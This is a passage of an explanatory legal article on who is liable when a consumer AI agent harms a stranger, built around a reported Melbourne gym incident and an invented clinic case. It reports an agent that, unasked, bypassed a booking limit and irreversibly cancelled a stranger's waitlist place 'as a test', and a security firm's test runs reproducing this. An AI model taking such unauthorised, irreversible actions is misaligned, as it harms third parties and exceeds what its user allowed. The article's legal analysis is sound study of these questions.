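# Who pays when a consumer's AI agent exploits a weak system: dividing liability among user, agent developer and platform

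## The parties and the rules for dividing a loss

A consumer agent is an AI system that carries out online tasks for a private person, using that person's accounts and tools. For example, a user asks in ordinary words for a place in a fitness class, and the agent opens the website, fills in the form and makes the booking. If the agent harms a stranger while carrying out a task, tort law governs who pays. A tort is an act or omission that harms a person or property and for which courts provide a remedy, usually money. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed its main principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

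Judges have had few chances to apply those principles to agents, and for now they have to work from older rules. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote in June 2026 that responsibility for an agent's actions remains unsettled in the United States. The American Law Institute's project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which began in 2024, is still in progress.

### How an agent acts on a website

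An agent has two main pieces of software, a model and a framework. The model takes in text and produces text, and can't click on anything by itself. The framework is the program around the model. It sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions (open this page, submit this form), reads the reply, carries out the action named in it, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

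The user gives the agent credentials, either a password or a digital token that the website accepts in place of one. The agent's requests then look much like requests from the user. The website should run an authorisation check, which confirms that whoever requests an action is allowed to take it. A customer is allowed to cancel only her own booking, for example, but if the website checks only for a login, her agent can cancel any customer's booking.

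The user is the person who sets the task and gives the agent access. The agent developer makes the agent. This may be one company, or a model developer that trains the model and a separate framework maker that writes the software that lets it act. The platform is the online service on which the agent acts, including the supplier of the service's software. The third party is the person who suffers the harm and neither used the agent nor ran the platform.

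A user can permit an agent to do something that the platform has not permitted. Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, logged in to Amazon accounts at the account holders' request, and in March 2026 a federal court ordered a preliminary halt. Frankfurt Kurnit quotes the judge as reasoning that Comet had the user's permission but was "without authorization by Amazon". The case concerned a computer-access statute, not a tort claim by an injured stranger, but the same distinction matters when a user says they only gave the agent their own login.

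In an invented case that illustrates the rules, a user asks an agent to book an early appointment at a specialist clinic. The clinic's booking system lacks an authorisation check, the same flaw that a consumer agent exploited at a Melbourne gym. The agent cancels another patient's appointment to make room, and that patient suffers a loss of 100,000 dollars.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient's most likely claim is negligence. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. She would also have to show that she suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, and that the breach was a factual cause of it, meaning that the damage would not have happened without the breach. Finally, the link between the breach and the damage must be close enough to justify liability, which typically depends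 on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. English courts use much the same test, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *AI liability*.

A duty of care is hard to establish when the defendant is several steps away from the patient. The fullest recent treatment is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of existing law that Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, published in July 2026. It binds no court, though courts have cited the taskforce's earlier statements. Whittaker summarises its position in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable if the harm came from a use that was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

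A consumer agent fits neither description of a developer's product very well. It is general-purpose, but its developer built it to act on other people's websites and could hardly claim that this use was unforeseeable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce also thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce was less sure about very autonomous systems. A&O Shearman reports that it accepted that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for these systems without developing the law further.

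To decide whether a defendant breached its duty of care, American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes the test as a comparison of costs, in which a defendant was careless if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. Suppose the clinic could have added the missing check for $500, and leaving it out created a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so the clinic should have added the check.

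The patient would have kept her appointment if the user's request, the agent's exploit or the clinic's flaw had been absent, so each was a factual cause of her loss. But for liability, the test applies to a defendant's careless act, not mere involvement, and the user may not have been careless in making the request. Against the agent developer, the patient has to show that more careful development would have prevented this particular cancellation, and she has very little information about how the agent works. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a doctor pays for the chance that a patient lost. If better safeguards would have had a 40% chance of preventing the cancellation, the award under that rule would be 40% of the loss, or 40,000 dollars.

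### Claims over a defective product

Under product liability, the patient would need to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. She would not need to prove that the seller was careless, which is why lawyers call this strict liability.

That claim has two problems, though it sounds like the better one. The first is that software may not count as a product. Many American courts have limited the doctrine to tangible goods, although the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes more recent decisions going the other way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a district court treated a chatbot as a product for claims based on defects in its design, such as an alleged lack of age verification. It also let claims proceed against Google as a component maker, because the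 chatbot allegedly ran on Google's model. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose model is used in another company's agent. The court was deciding only which claims could go ahead and had not ruled on the facts. In England, the strict-liability statute probably doesn't cover pure software.

The other problem is the type of defect, because strict liability in its full form applies to manufacturing defects, where something goes wrong in production. Herbosch points out that most harmful AI outputs come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. For a design defect, courts commonly weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether the maker could reasonably have made it safer, which looks a lot like negligence again. The developer also has a duty to warn, but a warning to the user doesn't protect a patient who never saw the agent.

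### Loss that is only money

Courts are more willing to compensate injury and property damage than purely financial loss, such as lost revenue. Financial loss can spread further than the harm from a crash, which injures the people in its path. When a booking system fails, anyone whose plans depended on it can lose money, and so can the people who depended on them. A&O Shearman, discussing model developers, notes that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty towards such an indeterminate class. For purely financial loss, the courts require a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, which covers the January 2026 draft.

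A lot therefore depends on what the patient's 100,000-dollar loss consists of. If the missed appointment lets her illness get worse, she has a physical injury, and her medical bills and lost wages follow from it. If she stays well but loses a contract because she had to travel again, her loss is purely financial. The clinic has arguably assumed some responsibility to her as its patient, but the user and the agent developer have never heard of her. In a purely financial case, she might therefore be able to sue only the clinic, regardless of who was at fault.

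Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a booking system might qualify. But this is a proposal, and a patient suing today couldn't count on it.

### Entrustment, vicarious liability and comparative fault

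Negligent entrustment makes a person liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is unfit to use it safely. For the user, the issue would be whether it was careless to give this agent this login.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the first party was not at fault. For example, an employer may have to pay for a crash that an employee negligently causes while driving on company business.

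Comparative fault divides a loss among the parties by percentage, according to how far each was at fault. It applies once a court has found more than one party to blame.

Only people and companies can be assigned one of those percentages. Software is not a legal person, so an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear legally relevant fault or compensate a victim (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If a juror thinks the agent was 20% to blame, that 20% has to go to the user, the agent developer, the platform or the patient, and mock jurors don't reliably assign it to the developer.

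### Dividing 100,000 dollars

Suppose the patient can recover her whole loss, and a jury puts 20% of the fault on the user, 30% on the agent developer and 50% on the platform. The amount she collects depends on her state's rule and on whether the user has any money. The lower rows of the table show the same case with the patient 10% at fault.

| Patient's fault | Rule | Collects if all can pay | Collects if the user has nothing |
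| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Several liability | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| None | Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10%, comparative negligence | Several liability | $90,000 | $72,000 |
| 10%, comparative negligence | Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 10%, any fault bars the claim | Either | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. The user owes 20,000 dollars, the agent developer 30,000 and the platform 50,000. If the user is judgment-proof, meaning he has too little money or insurance to pay what he owes, the patient does not receive the user's share.

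Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. She would probably pick the clinic or the agent developer, even though the developer was only 30% at fault. Many defendants believe their liability is limited to their own share of fault and learn otherwise "much to their surprise", according to Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*.

A defendant who pays more than its share can then claim contribution, which is the right to recover the excess from the other defendants. If the platform pays the full 100,000 dollars, it can claim 20,000 from the user and 30,000 from the agent developer. Ontario's Negligence Act, reproduced in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability*, combines the two rules. Wrongdoers are jointly and severally liable to the victim, but between themselves each contributes according to its degree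 of fault, unless a contract provides otherwise. Companies in the agent's supply chain will often have such a contract, so a model developer and a framework maker may divide their 30% quite differently from how a jury would.

A right to contribution is worth nothing against a user with no money, so someone else has to absorb his 20,000 dollar share. Nguyen and colleagues show from a series of cases that American courts and statutes that reallocate an uncollectible share mostly do so in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the loss. On the same approach, the agent developer and the platform would split the user's share 30 to 50, bringing the developer's total to 37,500 dollars and the platform's to 62,500.

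States differ on which rule applies. A 2016 chart by the law firm White and Williams lists Kentucky under several liability and Maine under joint and several. Other states make a defendant liable for the whole award only above some threshold of fault. If the threshold were 51%, the platform in this example, at 50%, would owe only 50,000 dollars, and the patient would again collect only 80,000 if the user had nothing. Vicarious liability can put a defendant over the threshold. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold.

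Some proposals would set the rule for AI specifically. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would have states treat the most advanced models as products and authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain.

Now suppose the patient ignored an email telling her that her appointment was gone, and the jury assigns her 10% of the fault. If the others keep their relative shares, the user bears 18%, the agent developer 27% and the platform 45%. Comparative negligence reduces the patient's award by 10%, to 90,000 dollars. If the user has no money, the patient collects 72,000 under several liability and can still collect the full 90,000 under joint and several liability. Some courts, however, make a plaintiff who was at fault share the shortfall, as happened in *Ambriz v. Kress*. Under that rule, the user's unpaid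 18,000 dollars would be split among the patient, the developer and the platform in the ratio 10 to 27 to 45, and the patient would receive about 87,800.

The older rule of contributory negligence bars her claim if she was at fault at all, so she recovers nothing because of the unread email. A common compromise bars the claim only if the victim's share of the fault reaches 50%, so she still recovers the 90,000 dollars.

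## The Melbourne gym booking

A real gym's booking system lacked a check similar to the one missing at the clinic. An Australian named Andrew, tired of competing for places in his gym's morning classes, asked an AI agent to book them for him. Within an evening, the agent had removed a stranger from a waitlist and couldn't put them back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates this to 30 April 2026.

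The agent's framework and model came from different developers. Andrew ran OpenClaw, an open-source framework, on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw that April because of what it cost to run, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

Andrew is head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company, according to Men's Fitness. He first told the story on the company's website, in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. It didn't draw wide attention until 10 August 2026, when the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) published a fuller account. By then there had been several disclosures about AI companies' own models breaking into outside systems.

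### What the agent did

Andrew asked the agent for a place in a popular class. Minutes later it reported that, without being asked to look, it had found a way to book him in weeks or months ahead, well past the gym's limit.

He was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent told him that, as a test, it had cancelled the place of the person who was first in line. He was now third. Andrew told it to undo this. At 8.48 pm it replied that it couldn't, and that the other person would have to rejoin at the back of the queue.

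Andrew then had the agent email the company that supplied the gym's booking software, explaining the flaw and suggesting fixes. He approved the email before it went out. The agent had not offered to write it, and Andrew wrote in his post that he "had to tell it to write that email".

Almost all of this comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products. He wrote in his post that the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations. The evidence that it did cancel one is in the messages the ABC quoted. He has since deleted the post and turned down an interview with the BBC. The software supplier told the ABC it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic didn't respond.

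TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes a later experiment that makes the story easier to believe. The security firm Aikido built an imitation gym website with the same two weaknesses and connected it to OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers never told the agent to exploit a weakness, but it booked past the limit in nine of ten runs, including five in which it did so after the user's first message. In two runs it cancelled another customer's reservation.

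Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate, since two cancellations in ten are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The model also ran without its "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem in text before acting, and Aikido said more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals. So the test shows that this model could do what Andrew described, but not how often other agents would.

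### The missing authorisation check

The agent used the booking system's API, an interface through which programs send instructions directly to the service, rather than clicking through the gym's web pages. The three relevant instructions are those for creating a reservation, joining a waitlist and cancelling a reservation.

This kind of instruction includes proof of who has logged in and identifies the booking or member it concerns. The service should check that the two match. It did so when the agent tried to make a reservation or join a waitlist for another member, and refused because Andrew's login didn't match that member. But it didn't check when the agent sent a cancellation, so it deleted the stranger's place.

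This is also why the agent couldn't repair the damage. To put the stranger back, it had to send an instruction to join the waitlist on the stranger's behalf, and the service did check that instruction. The agent told Andrew this was a "classic one-way security bug".

A separate weakness made it possible to get around the booking limit. In Aikido's imitation, only the web pages enforced the limit, so an instruction sent straight to the API could bypass it. The real system may have worked the same way.

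Neither weakness is unusual. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, calls the missing comparison "broken object level authorization" and ranked it first in its 2023 list of API risks. It recommends an authorization check wherever a service receives a record's identifier and acts on that record. A person with modest technical skill could have exploited the gym's flaw by hand, but few would go to that trouble for a fitness class.

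### Before or after Andrew asked

Reports differ on when the agent cancelled the stranger's place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the cancellation after Andrew asked about the waitlist, as do TechRepublic and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts it before he asked. Men's Fitness also describes the agent as reporting something it had "already" done.

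In the ABC passage quoted by the security technologist Schneier (2026) in *AI Genie in the Wild*, Andrew asked if a move to the top of the waitlist was possible, and the agent "came back" and told him that it had removed someone while testing its capabilities. The removal could have happened before or after he asked. "Came back" suggests that the agent tried it after he asked, and the first person on that waitlist would be an odd choice for a test if the waitlist hadn't come up. The removal therefore seems more likely to have followed his question, but only the agent's logs, with a time for each instruction, could confirm this.

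The order matters because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time. If the cancellation came first, Andrew had asked only for a class. He could then have been careless only in giving the agent access to his account, or in leaving it running after it reported a way past the booking limit.

If the question came first, his position is worse. He knew that the agent had just got around one of the gym's rules for him, and he then asked for something he could get only by disadvantaging other people, since he could not move from fourth to first on the waitlist unless the three people ahead of him left it or dropped behind him.

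Even then, he asked whether a move was possible but did not tell the agent to make one. A human assistant would probably have answered the question and waited. Whether Andrew could expect the same from OpenClaw depends partly on what he knew about it. Krebs on Security (2026) had reported in March that OpenClaw was designed to take the initiative for its user and was most useful with complete access to the user's digital life. As a head of AI, Andrew was more likely than most users to know that.

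The order also affects the agent developer. If the agent cancelled a stranger's place when the user had asked only for a class, the developer can't easily blame the user for misusing the agent.

### Who was to blame

The security researcher Florian Roth held Andrew responsible. In posts on X that The Next Web summarises, he argued that the talk of a runaway agent was misleading, because Andrew had asked about first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. This is a good argument only if Andrew asked before the cancellation.

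Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* sided with Andrew. Companies that promote AI agents nearly always use bookings as their example, and hardly anyone would think to tell the agent not to hack anything or remove anyone from a list. In court, this would help a user who had done what the advertising suggested, and weaken a developer's claim that it couldn't have foreseen the use.

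The argument doesn't fit Andrew's case perfectly, though. Engadget describes Anthropic as the company behind his agent, but Anthropic supplied only the model, and Andrew connected it to OpenClaw himself. The argument would be stronger against a company that sells a finished booking agent under its own name.

In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, Graham Barlow writes that the gym's system should never have been so easy to break. He now ends his prompts with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The instruction is easy to add, but the model may not follow it, whereas an authorisation check on the server works whatever the model does.

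A court could find Andrew, the developers and the platform all at fault. Hayden Delaney, a technology partner at the law firm Thomsons, told the ABC that the possible defendants were the user, whoever designed the agent software, the model developer and even the operator of the vulnerable system. He left out the agent because only a legal person can be liable.

Delaney called the whole area "unknown" in Australia, but thought that existing law could apply to someone who acted recklessly or a business that supplied a defective service. The result would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. That last condition would make some consumer-law claims hard to bring against Andrew, who was booking a class for himself.

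### What each party could have done

Andrew and four other parties each had some chance to prevent the cancellation. Their chances were far from equal.

| Party | What it did | What it knew or could have known | Cheap precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User (Andrew) | Gave the agent access to his gym account | The agent had already found a way past the booking limit | Require his approval before any cancellation |
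| Framework maker (OpenClaw) | Wrote software that acts without waiting for approval | Users would connect it to real accounts | Make approval the default for irreversible actions |
| Model developer (Anthropic) | Trained the model that generated the cancellation | Its own tests had found risky actions taken without permission | More testing and training on when to ask first, though this may not be cheap |
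| Booking-software supplier | Left the check off cancellations | This type of flaw was first on OWASP's 2023 list of API risks | Use the check it already had for reservations and waitlists |
| Gym | Ran its bookings on the supplier's software | Probably nothing about the flaw | Ask the supplier about activity logs, alerts and ways to reverse changes |

The supplier could have prevented the cancellation most easily. It had already written the right check for two instructions and needed only to apply it to a third. That would have stopped the cancellation whether it came from an agent, a script or a gym member. A place on one waitlist is worth very little, so the expected harm to any one person was small. But Andrew's post calls the supplier "a major software provider", and the flaw potentially exposed the members of every gym that used the system. The Learned Hand test weighs the total expected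 harm to all those members against the cost of adding one check.

Anthropic had some warning too. Before releasing Opus 4.6, it published a document saying that the model could at times be "overly agentic" when writing code or using a computer, TechRepublic reports. So Anthropic knew about the general tendency, but it is harder to say whether it could have removed it cheaply.

Requiring the user to approve the cancellation would probably have worked if the request was clear. Most users wouldn't know from "Cancel reservation 4812?" that the reservation belonged to someone else. Restricting the agent's credentials, which TechRepublic also recommends, would have helped only if the gym's system could issue a login that allowed bookings but not cancellations. An ordinary member's login has to allow cancellations, because members cancel their own classes.

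Someone could also have limited the harm afterwards. Andrew reported the flaw to the software supplier, but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had contacted the person who lost their place. A call to the gym's front desk might have got them back on the list. If the loss had been serious, a court would probably ask why nobody made that call.

### The government's advice

The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, published advice treating the incident as an example of specification gaming. This is when an AI system finds a shortcut that technically meets its objective but conflicts with what the user meant.

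ASD told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve their actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. It said organisations that provide online services should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. Software developers should test their software's security in proportion to their size and risk, scan it for weaknesses and properly authenticate its users. The notice had no separate advice for companies that make agents.

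Most people would call booking a gym class a low-risk task, so Andrew could have followed the first piece of advice and still had the same result. Following the advice on human approval would have made a difference. The guidance as a whole doesn't set the legal standard of care, but in later cases a claimant could cite it as evidence that by August 2026 a careful user or website operator had reason to expect this kind of incident.

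### Why nobody reported a claim

None of the published accounts mentions a legal claim by the person the agent removed, who may not know what happened. They lost a waitlist place for one class and suffered no injury or property damage. They may not have lost any money either, since being first on the waitlist for a class doesn't guarantee a place in it.

Suppose they had paid 30 dollars for a class somewhere else. If Andrew was 20% at fault, he would owe six dollars, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

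The law would also be a problem, because Australian courts, like English ones, generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, as the legal journal Hearsay explains. In *Mallonland Pty Ltd v Advanta Seeds Pty Ltd*, the High Court of Australia held in 2024 that a producer of contaminated sorghum seed owed no duty of care to prevent the income losses of farmers who had bought it. Those farmers had at least planted the producer's seed, whereas the gym member had no dealings with OpenClaw or Anthropic. A claim against the gym over the service it had promised might be easier, since the member was its customer, but it would still be for 30 dollars.

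Vicarious liability wouldn't offer an easy way round this, since Australian courts largely confine it to employment.

### How Victoria divides a loss

Melbourne is in Victoria, where Part IVAA of the Wrongs Act 1958 sets up proportionate liability for some claims. According to Lawyers Weekly, all Australian states and territories introduced such rules after an insurance crisis in 2001 and 2002. Victoria's date from 2003. Builders often use these rules to pass part of a claim to their subcontractors. If a subcontractor is insolvent, the customer bears that part of the loss.

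Part IVAA covers claims for economic loss or property damage arising from a failure to take reasonable care, and claims for misleading conduct under consumer law (*Proportionate Liability Update*, 2018). It doesn't cover claims arising out of an injury, which the Act defines to include disease (*Part IVAA Proportionate Liability*, 2007). Those claims generally fall under joint and several liability.

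Where Part IVAA does apply, a defendant can argue that other people, whom the Act calls concurrent wrongdoers, also caused the loss. The court limits each defendant's payment to the share it considers just, given that defendant's responsibility. When it sets the shares, it must ignore anyone who is not a party to the case, unless that person has died or is a company that has been wound up (Australian Government Solicitor, 2015). A gym that wanted to pay less because of the agent developer's fault would therefore have to bring the developer into the case. The claimant would then have to make their own claim against the developer to collect the developer's share.

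Courts have not settled who can count as a concurrent wrongdoer. Lander & Rogers' *Proportionate liability under part IVAA of the Wrongs Act 1958 (Vic)* describes a dispute over defects in an aged care home. The owner sued the architect for negligence and the builder for breach of contractual warranties, a claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness. The architect wanted to count the builder as a concurrent wrongdoer and pay only its own share. The owner argued that the builder could count only if the claim against it was also for failing to take reasonable care. On 9 September 2026 a Victorian judge found "doubt and debate" in the earlier cases and left the question for trial.

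How much a victim of an AI agent recovers could depend on the same question. Suppose the agent helped cause a purely financial loss, but its developer owed the victim no duty of care. If causing the loss is enough to make the developer a concurrent wrongdoer, the platform can subtract the developer's share from what it pays, and the victim can't recover that share from anyone. If the developer must also be open to a negligence claim, the platform can't subtract that share.

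### The facts of the clinic example

In the clinic example, the booking system has the same flaw as the gym's, but the loss is large enough to sue over. A man asks a consumer agent to get him the earliest possible appointment at a specialist clinic and gives it his own login to the clinic's booking system. He doesn't ask it to displace another patient. Unlike Andrew, he has had no sign that the agent will get around a service's rules.

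The clinic bought its booking system from a software supplier, and the two together are the platform. The system checks who is making an appointment or joining a waitlist but not who is cancelling. The agent cancels another patient's appointment, books the free slot for the user and can't restore the original booking. Nobody warns the patient, who finds out when she arrives. By the time the clinic can see her, her illness has worsened, and the extra treatment and lost wages come to $100,000. She has never dealt with the user or the agent developer, and she has not been careless.

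Her loss results from a physical injury, so Part IVAA would not apply to it in Victoria, and she could recover all of it from the platform if the platform was liable.

Part IVAA would apply if the patient's health were unaffected and she instead lost a contract worth 100,000 dollars. If the user and the developer were also parties to the case, the platform would owe 50,000 dollars, the developer 30,000 and the user 20,000, and the patient would bear the shortfall if any of them couldn't pay. If she sued the platform alone and it failed to bring in the others, the court would have to ignore their fault, and the platform could owe the whole amount. But she would first have to persuade the court that the defendants owed her a duty to prevent purely financial loss, so she is more likely to win a claim for injury, which Part IVAA doesn't cover.

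## Lending a car and lending an account: negligent entrustment

The clinic patient will struggle to show that the user made a careless request, since he asked only for the earliest appointment. She could argue instead that he was careless in giving this agent his login. That argument fits the doctrine of negligent entrustment, which courts developed mainly in cases about cars and guns. No court appears to have applied it to a consumer agent.

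### What the doctrine requires

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that many courts follow, states the rule in two sections. Under Section 308, a person who controls a thing or an activity is negligent if he lets someone else use the thing or carry on the activity when he knows or should know that the other person is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm. Section 390 covers supplying a chattel, meaning a movable object, to a person likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". The supplier is liable for the resulting physical harm if he knew, or had reason to know, of the danger.

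A claimant has to prove that the defendant controlled or supplied the thing, that the recipient was unfit to use it safely, that the defendant knew or should have known this, and that the unfitness caused the harm.

The two sections set different standards of knowledge. Section 390 applies when a person has "reason to know" a fact, which the Restatement defines as when a reasonable person would infer it from the information he already has. Section 308 applies when he "should know" it, meaning that a reasonably careful person would have found it out. So section 308 might require an ordinary user to look into an agent before connecting it to his accounts, while section 390 would not.

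In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), the Vermont Supreme Court extended liability for negligent entrustment beyond the owner of the entrusted property. Luella Wilson gave her grandnephew the money for a car. She knew that he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs. She told the salesman about the licence and the tests, but he sold her grandnephew the car anyway. A passenger, Mark Vince, suffered serious injuries in a crash and sued Wilson, the dealer and the salesman.

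Courts in some other states had limited the doctrine to defendants who owned the thing or had a right to control it. One Illinois court held that a father was not liable after he sold a car to his son, knowing that the son had a drinking problem and no licence. The Vermont court rejected that limit and held that a jury could find Wilson negligent. It also held that the trial judge should have let the jury consider the claims against the dealer and the salesman. The main question was whether each defendant knew or should have known that the handover was foolish.

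The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue* reports that Wilson had lent $6,300, faced liability of $950,000, and was fighting to keep her savings and her home. A victim who wins an entrustment claim against an ordinary person may still not collect most of the award.

Knowing about a person's problems is not always enough to establish negligent entrustment, though. In *Barbagallo v. Gregory* (1988), the Vermont Supreme Court considered a mother's state of mind when she lent her car to her son. A later decision on the Vermont Judiciary's website concerned a shop that sold a snowmobile to an alcoholic who had recently started drinking again. The trial court held that knowing about the relapse was not enough for the shop to know that she would get drunk and mishandle the machine.

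### The user who hands over a login

In the clinic example, the user controlled his login. The agent could use it only because he had supplied it, and he could have changed the password at any time. Section 390 is an awkward fit because a password is not a movable object, but section 308 avoids that problem because it also covers activities. The user could reply that he never had the right to cancel other people's appointments and so could not have lent it to anyone. That is true, but the agent needed his login to reach the unguarded cancellation function.

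If the agent tended to get around a service's rules to finish a task, it was probably unfit to use the account unsupervised, and that tendency also caused the harm. The result would be different if the clinic's website had wrongly listed the other patient's appointment as the user's own. A careful human assistant might have cancelled it too, so the agent's unfitness would not have caused the harm.

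The patient's worsened illness counts as physical harm under section 390, so her main difficulty is proving what the user knew. The clinic user had seen no sign that his agent would break a rule. Andrew, in the gym case, saw one within minutes, but only after he had handed over his login. Under *Barbagallo*, the test is what he knew when he handed it over. A court might treat each new request as a fresh entrustment, or the claimant could rely on a related form of negligence. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) considers negligent hiring, which means choosing someone likely to cause harm, and negligent supervision, which means failing to train or oversee them. Negligent supervision fits Andrew's case better because he learned of the problem while the agent was still working for him.

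A cautious user might tell the agent to book an appointment and do nothing else. Insurance Journal's *Vermont Court to Reconsider Case of Borrowed Keys in Fatal Car Crash* (2013) describes a case that involved a similar restriction. Seth Colby gave Kim Lamotte the keys to a third person's car after Lamotte promised not to drive it. Lamotte said he only wanted to unload some boxes and listen to the radio, but he drove the car and died in a crash. The state's Supreme Court sent the case back to decide whether Colby reasonably believed the promise. The comparable question for an AI agent is whether the user reasonably relied on a written instruction that the software might not follow.

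### A recipient that isn't a person

Both sections of the Restatement concern handing something over to another person. In an earlier case quoted in *Vince*, the Vermont court said that liability arises from the negligence of both the lender and the driver. An agent can't be negligent, because it is not a legal person. On a strict reading, a negligent entrustment claim therefore fails even if the user knew full well how the agent tended to behave.

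The patient can get round this by calling her claim ordinary negligence. Engstrom, Lahav and colleagues (2017) argued in *Soto Amicus Brief* that entrustment has no special requirements of its own, and that a court should decide only whether the defendant took adequate precautions against the foreseeable risk when handing over his property. If they are right, the patient can argue that the user carelessly connected unsafe software to his clinic account.

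The professors supported families who had sued the maker and sellers of the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting, and the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the entrustment claim in 2019. The professors' broadest arguments are therefore unsafe to rely on. But courts in Idaho and Michigan had also described entrustment as an application of general negligence principles, and *Vince* took much the same approach.

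Animals are another comparison. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the law treats both animals and AI systems as property, and that a person harmed by an animal sues its owner or keeper. Under the Restatement (Third), an owner who knows that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category is strictly liable for the physical harm they cause. This liability also depends on the owner's knowledge and doesn't require the animal to be at fault. However, if most agents take shortcuts, the tendency isn't abnormal for an agent, and the owner of an ordinary animal is generally liable only if careless.

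Engstrom and colleagues list entrustment cases about golf carts and slingshots, which are not obviously dangerous objects. A user may therefore still be liable even if a login is not obviously dangerous either. Under the Restatement (Third), negligence depends on how likely the recipient is to misbehave, how severe the injury could be, and how burdensome a precaution would be. On this view, a login to a specialist clinic is more dangerous than a login to a gym, even if the software behind them is identical.

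Suppose one unsupervised booking in 10,000 ends in a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $10 per booking, and the minute a user would spend checking the agent's final step is probably worth less than that. The check is therefore worthwhile if the user has some idea that the risk exists and can tell from the screen whose appointment the agent is about to cancel.

### What a user should know about an agent

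Many users don't know what their agents might do. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that negligence is hard to apply to users because they can't always foresee an agent's choices, but he thinks it may fit better as the risks become common knowledge. Similarly, Mukherjee and Chang argue that in copyright cases, a user's general instruction is not evidence that he knew about the specific infringement that followed.

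The gym incident and the official advice that followed made it easier to argue that a reasonable user would have known about the risk, so a clinic booking that might have been blameless in April 2026 could be careless in December. The effect of a warning depends on the legal standard. An unread government notice doesn't give a user "reason to know" anything, but a court could find that he "should have known" what it contained. A warning on the screen where he enters his password would count under either standard.

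The warning would also have to be specific. A user who reads "AI can make mistakes" might expect the agent to book the wrong day, but not to remove a stranger's appointment. The snowmobile shop won its case even though it knew considerably more about its customer than that user would know about the agent.

Herbosch argues that the more able users are to make an informed choice, the more responsibility they should bear. His example is someone who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. He also accepts that some systems are too complex for a warning to convey the risks properly. Under this approach, a court would expect more of Andrew, who is a head of AI, than of the clinic user.

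A user who had read that agents sometimes break rules could still argue that he knew of no problem with his own agent. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954) supports this argument. The court noted that drivers under 25 have more accidents as a class, but that an owner who lends one of them a car is not negligent unless he has reason to believe this particular driver is incompetent.

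The comparison with young drivers is imperfect, because copies of the same model running in the same framework are much more alike than young drivers are. A test of one copy is therefore evidence about the others. For a user of the model and framework that Aikido tested, the two cancellations are more like a driver's own accident record than the average for an age group. Few ordinary users would have seen Aikido's results, but a user who had would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the risk.

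### The developer who supplies an agent

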